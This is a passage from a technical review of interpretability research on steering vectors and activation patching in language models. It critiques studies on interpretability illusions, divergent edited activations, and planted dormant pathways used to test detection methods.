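A concept direction can also steer a model strongly when it comes from a different kind of input than the one being edited. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed directions for six emotions, some from stories and some from images, in three models of about 8 billion parameters. They took activations about two thirds of the way through each network and added each direction at every image token while the model processed a picture of a face.

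In Qwen3-VL, this raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 4.96 on average and lowered that of the other five by 1.43, widening the gap by 6.39. Random directions of the same length, and directions perpendicular to the emotions, had almost no effect. The gap is more informative than the fall in the other five, which isn't evidence of selectivity by itself. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one word's logit lowers the log-probability of every other word.

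Directions from stories worked about as well as directions from images, although the cosine similarities between the two kinds were only 0.15 to 0.31. This supports Venkatesh and Kurapath's point that even if a direction works well, it may not be the one the model itself uses.

Xing and colleagues made large edits, each half the length of the average activation at the edited layer. If Zhou's ratio holds here, that is about three and a half natural gaps. Billa's edits were one natural gap long, so the two studies would be hard to compare even if they had used the same model.

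### When one layer is enough

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Gemma-3-4B to process a multiple-choice question the same way whether or not the user suggests a wrong answer. They then gave the original model such questions and applied a single full patch, replacing its activation at the final prompt token with the activation from a trained version. At layer 26, the patch recovered 78% of the accuracy gained from training. Patches at early layers recovered little.

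The 78% applies only to questions that the trained model got right and on which the original model followed the suggestion. The original model's accuracy on this set is zero by definition, so the patch could only raise it. Layer 26, which Gautam and colleagues call a middle layer, is late in a 34-layer network, and a full patch there at the final token partly copies the finished answer.

The comparison with another training method is also less informative than it looks. Patches from a model trained only to match its usual outputs recovered little, but in Gemma-3-4B that training barely reduced the tendency to follow wrong suggestions. On one of the two main tests, the rate of following them went from 52.0% to 52.4%. A donor that usually gives the wrong answer can't be expected to correct the receiver, so the low recovery is weak evidence that the donor solves the problem in a different way.

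A single edit does much less when other tokens or layers hold the same information, as they did for sentiment in the ablations by Tigges and colleagues. A full patch near the end of the network avoids this problem because the final token's activation already contains the relevant information from the other tokens. A directional patch at the same place would transfer only part of that activation, and Gautam and colleagues didn't report one.

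### Is a patched value carried along or computed afresh?

When a probe at a later layer no longer detects a patch, the blocks in between may have recomputed the concept, or the concept's direction may have rotated. Sanghavi patched depth in an image model, and the results don't rule out either explanation. The table shows how much of the change the probes at later layers detected, averaged over 20 pairs of images with very different depths.

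| Patched layer | 1 layer later | 2 layers later | 4 layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% | 18% |
| 11 | 48% | – | – | 48% |

Sanghavi concludes that patches in the middle layers last longest, but the difference between layers 5 and 8 is short-lived. After four layers, the probes register 17% and 18%.

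Rotation alone could produce many of these figures. Suppose the patch doesn't change the output of any later block, and the two images' depth coordinates are equally far apart at every layer. A probe at an angle θ to the patched direction would then measure a fraction cos θ of the change. An angle of about 40 degrees between the probes at layers 8 and 9 would give 76%, and about 80 degrees between those at layers 8 and 12 would give 18%. Henry found an average angle of 73 degrees between the first and last layers of a segment in language models, so rotations of this size are plausible. The 12% after layer 1 would need a rotation of about 83 degrees in a single block, which is harder to believe unless the early probes are very noisy.

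A simple baseline would separate the two explanations. Adding the patch vector to the saved, unedited activation at layer 12 and applying the layer 12 probe would give the output expected if the patch had reached that layer unchanged. Any difference from the probe's output in the actual patched run would come from the blocks' responses to the patch. Patching random directions would also help, since Sanghavi used them as a control for ablation but not for patching.

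Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied a concept that the model has to infer from a conversation, its partner's level of expertise. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 discussions about planning a research project. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. Okamoto and Sarti trained probes to predict the partner's level from the activation at the last token before each turn. Accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80 and fell almost to chance, 25%, by layer 40. A probe for the speaker's own level, which follows from its instructions, stayed above 60% at every layer.

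They then paired conversations that differed in one participant's expertise and added the difference between the two activations, g − h, to the receiver's activation, h. The result is g, so this is a full patch rather than a directional one. They measured its effect with the partner-expertise probe at the last layer they sampled.

| Patched layer | Normalised effect |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 |
| 36 | 0.86 |
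| 40 and later | above 0.90 |

A patch at the readout layer scored 1.01, which confirms that the measure works. Random vectors of the same length produced no comparable rise. Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model represents a partner's expertise in early layers but doesn't use it until the second half of the network.

The evidence for this is weak. As a full patch moves closer to the readout layer, its effect must approach 1 for any readout, whether or not the readout is related to expertise. Probes could hardly detect the partner's expertise in the later layers, so the readout may have responded to some other difference between the two conversations. The failure at layer 8 also has a simple explanation. The patch changed one token and left the partner's messages as they were, so later attention layers could read the original level of expertise from them again.

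The patches also seem to have had almost no effect on the model's next-token probabilities, even at late layers, where the probe's reading followed the patch. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but the divergence between the probabilities with and without the patch was only about 10⁻⁸. This is probably because one token held nearly all the probability in both runs and the patch only changed which unlikely tokens ranked just below it.

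### Different edits can end up looking alike

An edit can also persist but become less specific. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven language models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations and to name the concept. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts outside its training set, with no false alarms.

Researchers added vectors at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and tracked the difference between the steered and unsteered activations up to layer 41. They defined a detection direction as the average of the layer 41 differences over many training concepts. For 18 new concepts, the cosine between the difference and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41.

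This makes the edits harder to tell apart. If the parts of the differences outside the shared direction are unrelated, the angle between two concepts shrinks from about 88 degrees to about 56. Measuring how far the final activation moved would therefore reveal little about which concept the researcher had added. Some specific information survives, since the model could still name 78% of the new concepts.

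Fonseca Rivera and Africa also fitted one linear map, with a constant term, that predicts the difference at layer 41 from the vector added at layer 28. On new concepts, its predictions had an average cosine of 0.85 with the actual differences, compared with 0.44 for rescaling the added vector. Most of this improvement doesn't require information about individual concepts, because predicting the detection direction every time should give a cosine of about 0.75.

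The predicted differences worked as edits. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa added them directly at layer 41, the model reported an injection with probability 0.503, compared with 0.502 when they steered at layer 28. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, and adding random noise gave 0.309.

These models had learned to give similar reports for every concept, so some convergence was expected. A similar map fitted to the original Gemma had a cosine of 0.79, which suggests that later layers transform added vectors fairly regularly even without this training. This doesn't show whether the original model also has a strong shared direction.

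### Predicting side effects

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to identify directions that steer cleanly before anyone uses them. Duan took 300 sparse autoencoder units in each of four language models and, at the last token of many Wikipedia passages, added one unit of each decoder direction. Two scores summarised the results:

- Stability is the average cosine between an edit's effect on the logits in one passage and its average effect over all passages.
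- Collateral is the number of units in a later autoencoder that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the edit's effect on the logits.

The predictors were measured in the unedited model and covered how crowded the neighbourhood of a unit's decoder direction is, how often and how strongly the unit is active, which other units are active with it, and which words its direction promotes directly. Crowding should matter because, under the first-order prediction, editing a direction that overlaps with many others disturbs more of them. In all four models, these predictors did better than how often or how strongly the unit is active alone, though only weakly in Gemma.

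Duan then ranked units that the predictor hadn't seen and compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked units on new passages. The two groups had similar predicted effect sizes.

| Model | More stable? | Less collateral? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Yes | Yes |
| Pythia-70M | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | Partly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Yes |

The most useful predictor also varied between models. Crowding mattered most in GPT-2, while the words a direction promotes mattered most for predicting collateral effects in Pythia. A rule from GPT-2 therefore may not work in Llama. Enlarging the Llama autoencoder from 32,000 to 128,000 units preserved the predictive signal but made selecting clean units less reliable.

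Both scores can mislead. The selection test ignored the sign of the cosine when measuring stability. Suppose an edit pushes the logits one way in 60% of passages and exactly the opposite way in the rest. Its signed score is 0.2, but its unsigned score is 1, so the test would count it as completely stable even though it reverses the intended effect in 40% of passages.

The collateral score counts every large enough change as a side effect, including changes that a real occurrence of the concept would produce. A directional patch allows a fairer test because it has a donor. If the donor and receiver differ only in gender, the units that differ between their runs should change, and changes in any other units are collateral.

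An edit's length may be the simplest predictor of its side effects. Billa measured how much each steering vector changed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the vector's length. The mammal/bird vector had a length of 58 and caused a divergence of 0.010, while the Europe/Asia vector was about twice as long and caused about six times as much divergence. Comparisons of side effects between concepts therefore need edits of equal length. Otherwise, they may mostly reflect how far apart each concept's class means are.

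Side effects can be small even with a large edit. When Xing and colleagues steered emotions in Qwen3-VL, the model changed its answer about the person's emotion for 47% of the photographs on average, but its answer about their gender for only 2%. Anger and fear also moved the model's judgment of a situation towards "dangerous", and happiness moved it towards "safe", but this is probably a natural consequence of the emotion and not a side effect.

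### Why the same edit fails on some inputs

A steering vector that works well on average can still fail on many inputs. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect varies widely between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Part of the variation came from incidental features of their multiple-choice questions, such as whether the desired answer was option A or B.

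Braun and colleagues (2025) compared the activation differences of individual pairs of training examples. They found that steering works better when these differences point in similar directions and when the two classes are well separated.

An example with two pairs shows why agreement between the differences matters. In both cases below, the average difference is (1, 0), so the researcher would use the same steering vector.

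| Differences for the two pairs | Cosine with the average | Distance between the edit and the pair's own difference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | 0.32 | 3.0 |

The vector in the first row is close to the change that either input would undergo naturally, but the one in the second row misses most of that change for both inputs. A directional patch doesn't fix this, because it still moves every activation along the same line.

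Billa's analysis of individual prompts adds another cause of failure. In 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the concept, the prompt's coordinate along the steering direction was negative, which Billa attributes to the model not representing the concept for that prompt. Another 10% to 35% of failures looked the same as successes on every measure, with the correct word ranked second to fifth. These may be near misses, like the failures in Hu and colleagues' experiment that only the larger doses corrected.

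### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

Across the studies, probe accuracy alone was not enough to choose which layer to edit. In Billa's five factual tasks, linear probes were over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. Sanghavi's probes were equally accurate at layers 5 and 8, but a patch at layer 5 lost more of its strength in the next block than a patch at layer 8 did.

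Most of the evidence also suggests that edits at later layers are better at changing the answer. Fewer layers remain to counteract a late edit, and its direct effect accounts for more of the result, so its success doesn't show that the model normally uses the concept at that layer.

The studies conflict on whether steering works in the middle of the network. Billa tried to make two models answer "Paris" to questions about London. Steering at the middle layer changed nothing, but steering at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma and layer 13 of 16 in OLMo produced answers about Paris. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, steering against refusal worked from the middle layer onwards. For refusal, Billa measured readability by the separation between harmful and harmless prompts instead of logit-lens accuracy. This separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect across layers, so readability predicted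 the effect well for refusal, although it did so poorly for facts.

One possible explanation is that refusal affects a whole reply, so later layers need to use its direction, whereas the direction for a factual answer mainly has to make one word more likely. Another is that the factual edits were too small to leave an activation plateau at the middle layer. Billa steered by a single natural gap in most of the factual tests. Testing larger edits at the middle layer would help to decide between these explanations.

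## Can a patch succeed through a route the model does not normally use?

A larger edit may change an answer that a natural-sized edit doesn't, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses the same route to its output. The edit may have activated a dormant pathway, one that ordinary inputs don't use. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen even when both the direction and the size of the edit look reasonable, and they called the result an interpretability illusion.

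### Two axes and their diagonal

Suppose one component of a model has an activation with two entries. The first is 1 for the king sentence and 3 for the queen sentence, but no later layer uses it. Makelov and colleagues call such an axis causally disconnected. The second axis is dormant, meaning that its entry is 0 on every real input, but each unit added to it would raise the logit difference between "she" and "he" by 4. The model's own gender information reaches the output by another path and gives the king sentence a logit difference of −2.

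Now patch from the queen sentence, (3, 0), into the king sentence, (1, 0).

| Patch | Result | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Along the first axis | (3, 0) | −2 |
| Along the second axis | (1, 0) | −2 |
| Full patch | (3, 0) | −2 |
| Along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71) | (2, 1) | +2 |

Along the diagonal, the coordinates of the two sentences are 0.71 and 2.12. The patch adds (1, 1), which is the difference, 1.41, times the unit vector. The second entry is now 1, a value no real input produces, and the model answers "she".

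This works because a directional patch reads and writes along the same vector. On the diagonal, it reads gender from an axis that later layers ignore and writes to an axis that is unrelated to gender on real inputs. For a direction at an angle θ to the first axis, the patch changes the second entry by 2 cos θ sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to produce the donor's answer, would therefore converge to the diagonal if it could edit only this component.

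Patching along the difference of class means would avoid this particular problem. The dormant entry has the same average in both classes, so the difference of means lies along the first axis, and patching along that axis does not change the output.

### A case in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small, on the names task, where the model must complete a sentence about Mary and John with the name that appeared only once. According to earlier work on this task, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and contributes almost nothing to the task.

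Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. The donor and receiver differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch would make the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. They then tried to remove the disconnected part of each direction. This part is easy to identify inside the MLP because the layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on anything later.

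| Patch | Share of logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP, patching the single direction had a far larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it, and most of that effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, as in the two-axis example. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal.

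Another explanation of the MLP result is that the component may represent the concept twice, in ways that normally cancel, and the patch moves only one of the two representations. In the two-axis example, the change from king to queen is (2, 0), which equals (1, 1) plus (1, −1), and these two steps have opposite effects on the second entry. Makelov and colleagues can't rule out this explanation for the GPT-2 direction, but they consider it unlikely. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which contain no learned information about the order of names, they could still find a direction in it, with an even stronger effect.

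They expect the illusion to be common because most MLP layers meet the two conditions it needs. First, if an earlier component writes a concept into the stream and a later one reads it, an MLP in between also receives the concept, and its hidden activation will probably separate the two classes along some disconnected direction. Second, the MLP can write almost any vector to the stream, including the one the later component reads. Adding the disconnected direction to the hidden direction that writes this vector gives a direction that appears to carry the concept, whatever the MLP normally does.

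### Why the residual stream is safer, but not immune

Everything the model has computed at a token passes through the residual stream there, but the skip connection carries most of it around an MLP. A patch inside the MLP can therefore create a second copy of a signal that bypasses the MLP. Makelov and colleagues argue that a patch in the residual stream can't do this, and in the conference version of their paper they call such patches "safer and less prone to illusions".

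Their residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient of the later heads' attention to the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is direct evidence that the later heads read from a direction close to the one the patch changed.

This evidence applies to one direction, and the test behind it was weaker than the one for the MLP. Every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can affect some later layer, so Makelov and colleagues had to count a direction as disconnected if three particular heads couldn't read it, even though other components could still have responded to it.

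The illusion can still occur when all the information passes through one place, as in a toy network from Makelov and colleagues. The network turns a number x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second entry plus the third. The output is always x, and all the information passes through the hidden layer. Suppose the receiver's input is 1 and the donor's is 5.

- Patching along the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5.
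- Patching along the diagonal of the first two gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5.

On real inputs, the output comes entirely from the third entry. The diagonal patch leaves that entry at 1 and changes the output through the second entry, which is normally zero.

### Would the test reject a sound explanation?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". Their group includes the developers of DAS, and Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the paper they criticise.

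Their main objection is that a sound explanation can fail the same test. In the toy network, the model uses the third entry, so (0, 0, 1) is the correct direction. But the output ignores part of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the correct direction as an illusion.

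The figure of 1.8 depends on patching with a vector of length 0.45. A directional patch needs a unit vector, and the rescaled vector, (0, 0.89, 0.45), gives an output of exactly 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but here it removes the effect they report.

Still, the rescaled test doesn't help Makelov and colleagues much in this toy network, because it can't separate the illusory diagonal from the correct direction. The network has only one output, so removing the ignored part of any direction and rescaling leaves the same vector, up to sign, and the diagonal passes too. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6 and looks better than the correct direction. The test is more useful in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs and different directions leave different remainders.

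Wu and colleagues also argue more generally, without relying on this calculation, that a direction isn't faulty just because part of it is disconnected. Activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and there is no reason for all of that variation to affect later layers. A direction that tracks a concept well may therefore include some variation that has no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common.

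They also doubt the practical examples, starting with the MLP direction that flipped 4.2% of answers. They regard this as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right and their own work with DAS regularly produces much higher success rates. They reproduced both results, about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so the dispute is over how to interpret them.

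The patch removed 46.7% of the logit difference, which averaged about 3.5 on this task. At that average, the odds in favour of the right name fall from roughly 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. This is a substantial effect for a layer that normally contributes nothing, even though it rarely flips the answer. Wu and colleagues correctly point out that the logit measure can make a trivial change look large. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half of the logit difference without changing the answer, but the initial difference in that example is far smaller than the average here.

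Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS directions in GPT-2 XL to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only needs to produce one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model stores facts. The conference version acknowledges that the illusion seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. In the names experiment, however, the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

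After this exchange, Makelov and colleagues still have solid evidence that a patch inside a component can move the model towards the donor's answer even if that component normally plays no part in the task. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part isn't enough reason to reject a direction, and that neither practical example combines a high flip rate with a proper test on new inputs. They also suggest treating such results as discoveries about what a network could compute. That is reasonable for claims that a direction can control the output, but not for claims that the model uses it on ordinary text.

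### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An edit opens a dormant pathway when it produces an activation that real inputs don't. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that edits routinely produce such activations. The paper compares natural and edited activations for three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. In all three, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

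Some divergence from natural activations is almost unavoidable, for simple geometric reasons. Suppose all natural activations lie in a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first entry from a donor at (1, 0) and keeping the second from a receiver at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that patching one entry at a time will eventually produce activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

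They call a divergence harmless if later layers compute the same thing with it as without it. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, a patch that changes it from 3 to 1 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. A pernicious divergence changes the output through a pathway that natural inputs don't use. Whether that matters depends on the claim being made, and someone who only wants to control the model may not mind.

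Grant and colleagues also construct a case in which a difference of means opens a dormant pathway. A small network recognises class A if any of three hidden units is active. Class A has two natural activations and class B has two:

A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)

B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The third hidden unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four activations. The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit to 0.5. The network now answers A, but only because of a unit that no real A activates. Adding the same vector to the second B activation also changes the answer to A, but through a unit that real A's do activate. A researcher who checked only the answers would count both edits as equally successful and miss this difference.

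The size of the edit causes the problem in this example. Along the difference of means, both A activations have a coordinate of 0.58, while the B activations are at 0 and −0.58. Steering adds the full gap between the class averages, 0.87, which moves the first B activation past both A activations. A directional patch would set the coordinate to 0.58, so the third unit would stay at zero for both B activations. The patch would change the answer for the second B activation through the ordinary units but leave the answer for the first unchanged. A directional patch can therefore fail where steering succeeds, because only steering activates the dormant pathway.

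Such an edit can also have effects that do not show up in an experiment. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, that depends on a number supplied by the context. With their weights, an unedited B activation leads to C only when this number exceeds 1.25, but setting the dormant unit to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.75. If the number stayed below 0.75 in every context tested, the edit would appear to work perfectly.

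### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to change how DAS learns its directions. For each training patch, they collect natural activations that already have the values the patched one should have, and average them. If the patch puts the queen's gender into a sentence about royalty in Paris, the target would be the average activation for sentences about royal women in Paris. They then add a penalty for missing this target:

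L = ½‖h′ − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_target)

Here h′ is the patched activation. The total loss is the usual DAS loss plus ε times L, where ε sets the strength of the penalty.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small ε brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing the share of patches that produced the intended answer. In an artificial task with two known features, training only on a version of the penalty reduced the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also transferred better to classes left out of training.

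However, the penalty applies equally to harmful and harmless divergences, so some of the optimization goes toward removing harmless ones. A small divergence that remains may still activate a dormant unit. Grant and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say they have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful.

### Planting pathways to get a known answer

Testing such a method requires edits known to work through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created them by planting dormant pathways in four trained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One of their two main tasks uses sentences like "The king from Paris said that", and the other is choosing between "is" and "are".

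Each planted unit reads the input of a later MLP layer at the final token and computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is that input, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than u·x on any of the test sentences. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. If an edit pushes u·x above b, the unit becomes active and can push the answer either way. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

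- Silent: new units write directly to the output.
- Hijack: the units drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed: they drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: they drive 128 existing neurons, but never push any of them beyond its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen then made 1,405,500 edits to the residual stream across 928 configurations. The edits included full patches, multiples of the difference of means and several kinds of DAS. For every successful edit in a model with planted pathways, they switched the pathways off and repeated the run. If the answer changed back, they counted the edit as a wrong-mechanism success.

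Training made these successes much more likely. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task with silent, hijack or distributed pathways present, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and pathway. On the choice between "is" and "are", they did so in 47% to 76% of successes in Qwen but at most 7% in GPT-2, perhaps because GPT-2's own signal is strong on that task. All these edits were in the residual stream, so its role as a bottleneck did not prevent such successes.

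Liu and Chen also tested a restricted version of DAS that cannot use the 32 main directions of variation in the activations or the direction that DAS finds in the unmodified model. If the real gender signal lies in those excluded directions, the restricted version should fail. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of inputs. The same three kinds of pathway accounted for at least 76% of those successes.

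In GPT-2, a penalty similar to Grant and colleagues' helped ordinary DAS avoid these three kinds of pathway. It discouraged edits that moved later MLP activations, rather than the edited activation itself, away from their natural values. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied on the pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of the remaining ones still relied on the pathways.

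### Distance from natural activations can mislead

One obvious way to look for edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism is to check how far the edited activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen measured its distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest. They then scored how well each distance picked out the wrong-mechanism cases among successful edits, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

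On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger edit. The best score for either distance on any task was 0.62.

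Distance to the fitted surface is of some use. When Liu and Chen included failed edits, it scored 0.53 to 0.84 at identifying which edits a pathway dominated. But once a patch has succeeded, its closeness to natural activations is no reassurance that it works through a route the model normally uses. A more detailed description of natural activations, such as the basins that Finlayson and colleagues mapped, might do better, but Liu and Chen didn't test one.

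### Clamping what happens later

Their alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what the later layers do with the edit.

1. Run natural prompts and, for each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token. The range leaves out the lowest and highest 0.1% of values.
2. Make the edit and note the model's answer and logit difference.
3. Make the edit again, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the already clamped results of earlier ones.
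4. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the answer disappears, and divide by its typical size on natural prompts.

As a formula,

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD_natural|

where LD is the logit difference. Suppose an edit gives +3 in favour of "she", and one later neuron has risen to 5. In natural sentences that lead to "she", it never exceeds 2. If each unit of the neuron adds 1 to the logit difference, clamping it removes all 3. With a typical natural difference of 2.5, HPC is 1.2. An edit that changes only directions the later layers ignore has an HPC of zero, however far it is from natural activations.

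The table shows the range of AUROC scores across the four models and two tasks, again for successful edits only. For the last column, Liu and Chen moved each layer's neurons onto a surface fitted to nearby natural activations and then clamped them, which can reveal unusual combinations.

| Planted pathway | Distance to fitted surface | HPC, clamping ranges | HPC, with fitted surface |
|---|---|---|---|
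| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first three rows are partly a result of how Liu and Chen built the test. A silent unit's natural range is exactly zero, so clamping it to that range switches it off. This is nearly the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. Liu and Chen describe these scores as a sanity check and an upper bound.

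In-range pathways are the harder and more informative case. Simple clamping scored 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. The fitted surface scored higher, 0.73 to 0.85, in the Pythia models and for "is" and "are" in Qwen, but on the gender task it scored 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. No method tested was reliably better than chance on in-range pathways for gender in Qwen.

Individual results were also less stable than these ranges suggest. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card lowered the score for simple clamping from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853. Liu and Chen attribute this to small numerical differences that change the trained directions.

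### What happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen planted the dormant pathways themselves, so their results show what an edit can do when such a pathway exists, but not how often trained models contain one that an edit would use.

Liu and Chen looked for natural cases by calculating HPC in the same four models without planted pathways. They flagged a successful edit if its HPC exceeded 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For full patches, differences of means and ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits in any model and task, and none in Qwen.

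Restricted DAS gave different results in different models. The table shows its results when it was barred only from using the DAS direction and the largest direction of variation. "Names" is the task with Mary and John.

| Model and task | Success rate | Successes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 30.4% | 780 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, "is" or "are" | 32.7% | 841 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, names | 23.8% | 611 | 0 |
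| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 2.8% | 71 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "is" or "are" | 6.0% | 154 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, names | 8.0% | 206 | 0 |

In Pythia, the successes probably mean that the real signal extends beyond the directions Liu and Chen excluded, as expected from Wu and colleagues' view of distributed representations. In Qwen, about 32% of the successes on "is" and "are" depended on neurons outside their natural range. When four directions of variation were excluded instead of one, the share was 30% (47 of 155). Successes were rare, and only about 2% of all the restricted edits on this task both succeeded and had an HPC above 1.

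The flagged edits were all at the final token, at layer 20 of 28, and Liu and Chen call them only candidates. The edits drove neurons that are active on ordinary text beyond their usual values, rather than activating normally silent ones. They also produced larger margins than full patches at the same place. The edits may therefore be using the model's normal mechanism but pushing it too hard, which would be less worrying. In that case, HPC can exceed 1 even if the clamped model still gives the same answer.

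The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring. In models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 identified 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when the pathway stayed in range. HPC would therefore have missed almost all natural in-range pathways. It also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would be zero if an edit at "king" changed the answer through an unusual pattern of attention and left those neurons within their ranges.

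## Does a successful edit write a value the model goes on to compute with?

Clamping later neurons, as Liu and Chen did, tests the route by which an edit reaches the answer, but not what the edit changed along the way. If a researcher copies the queen's gender coordinate into the vector at "king" and the model switches from "he" to "she", later layers might now be processing a sentence about a woman, or the edit might only have made the word "she" more likely.

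A researcher could make any of three claims about this result, each stronger than the one before:

1. The edit changes the answer.
2. The change depends on this direction, because edits of the same length along other directions don't produce it.
3. Later layers compute with the new value as they would with one the model had arrived at itself.

We can test the strongest claim by keeping the edit and changing the rest of the sentence. If the claim is true and the prompt continues "was once a little", the edited model should favour "girl" over "boy". If the edit only promotes "she", the model would still favour "boy". Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this kind of test in a task where the correct consequence of every edit is known.

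### Editing a running state

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state has a visible part, with four possible values, and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order.

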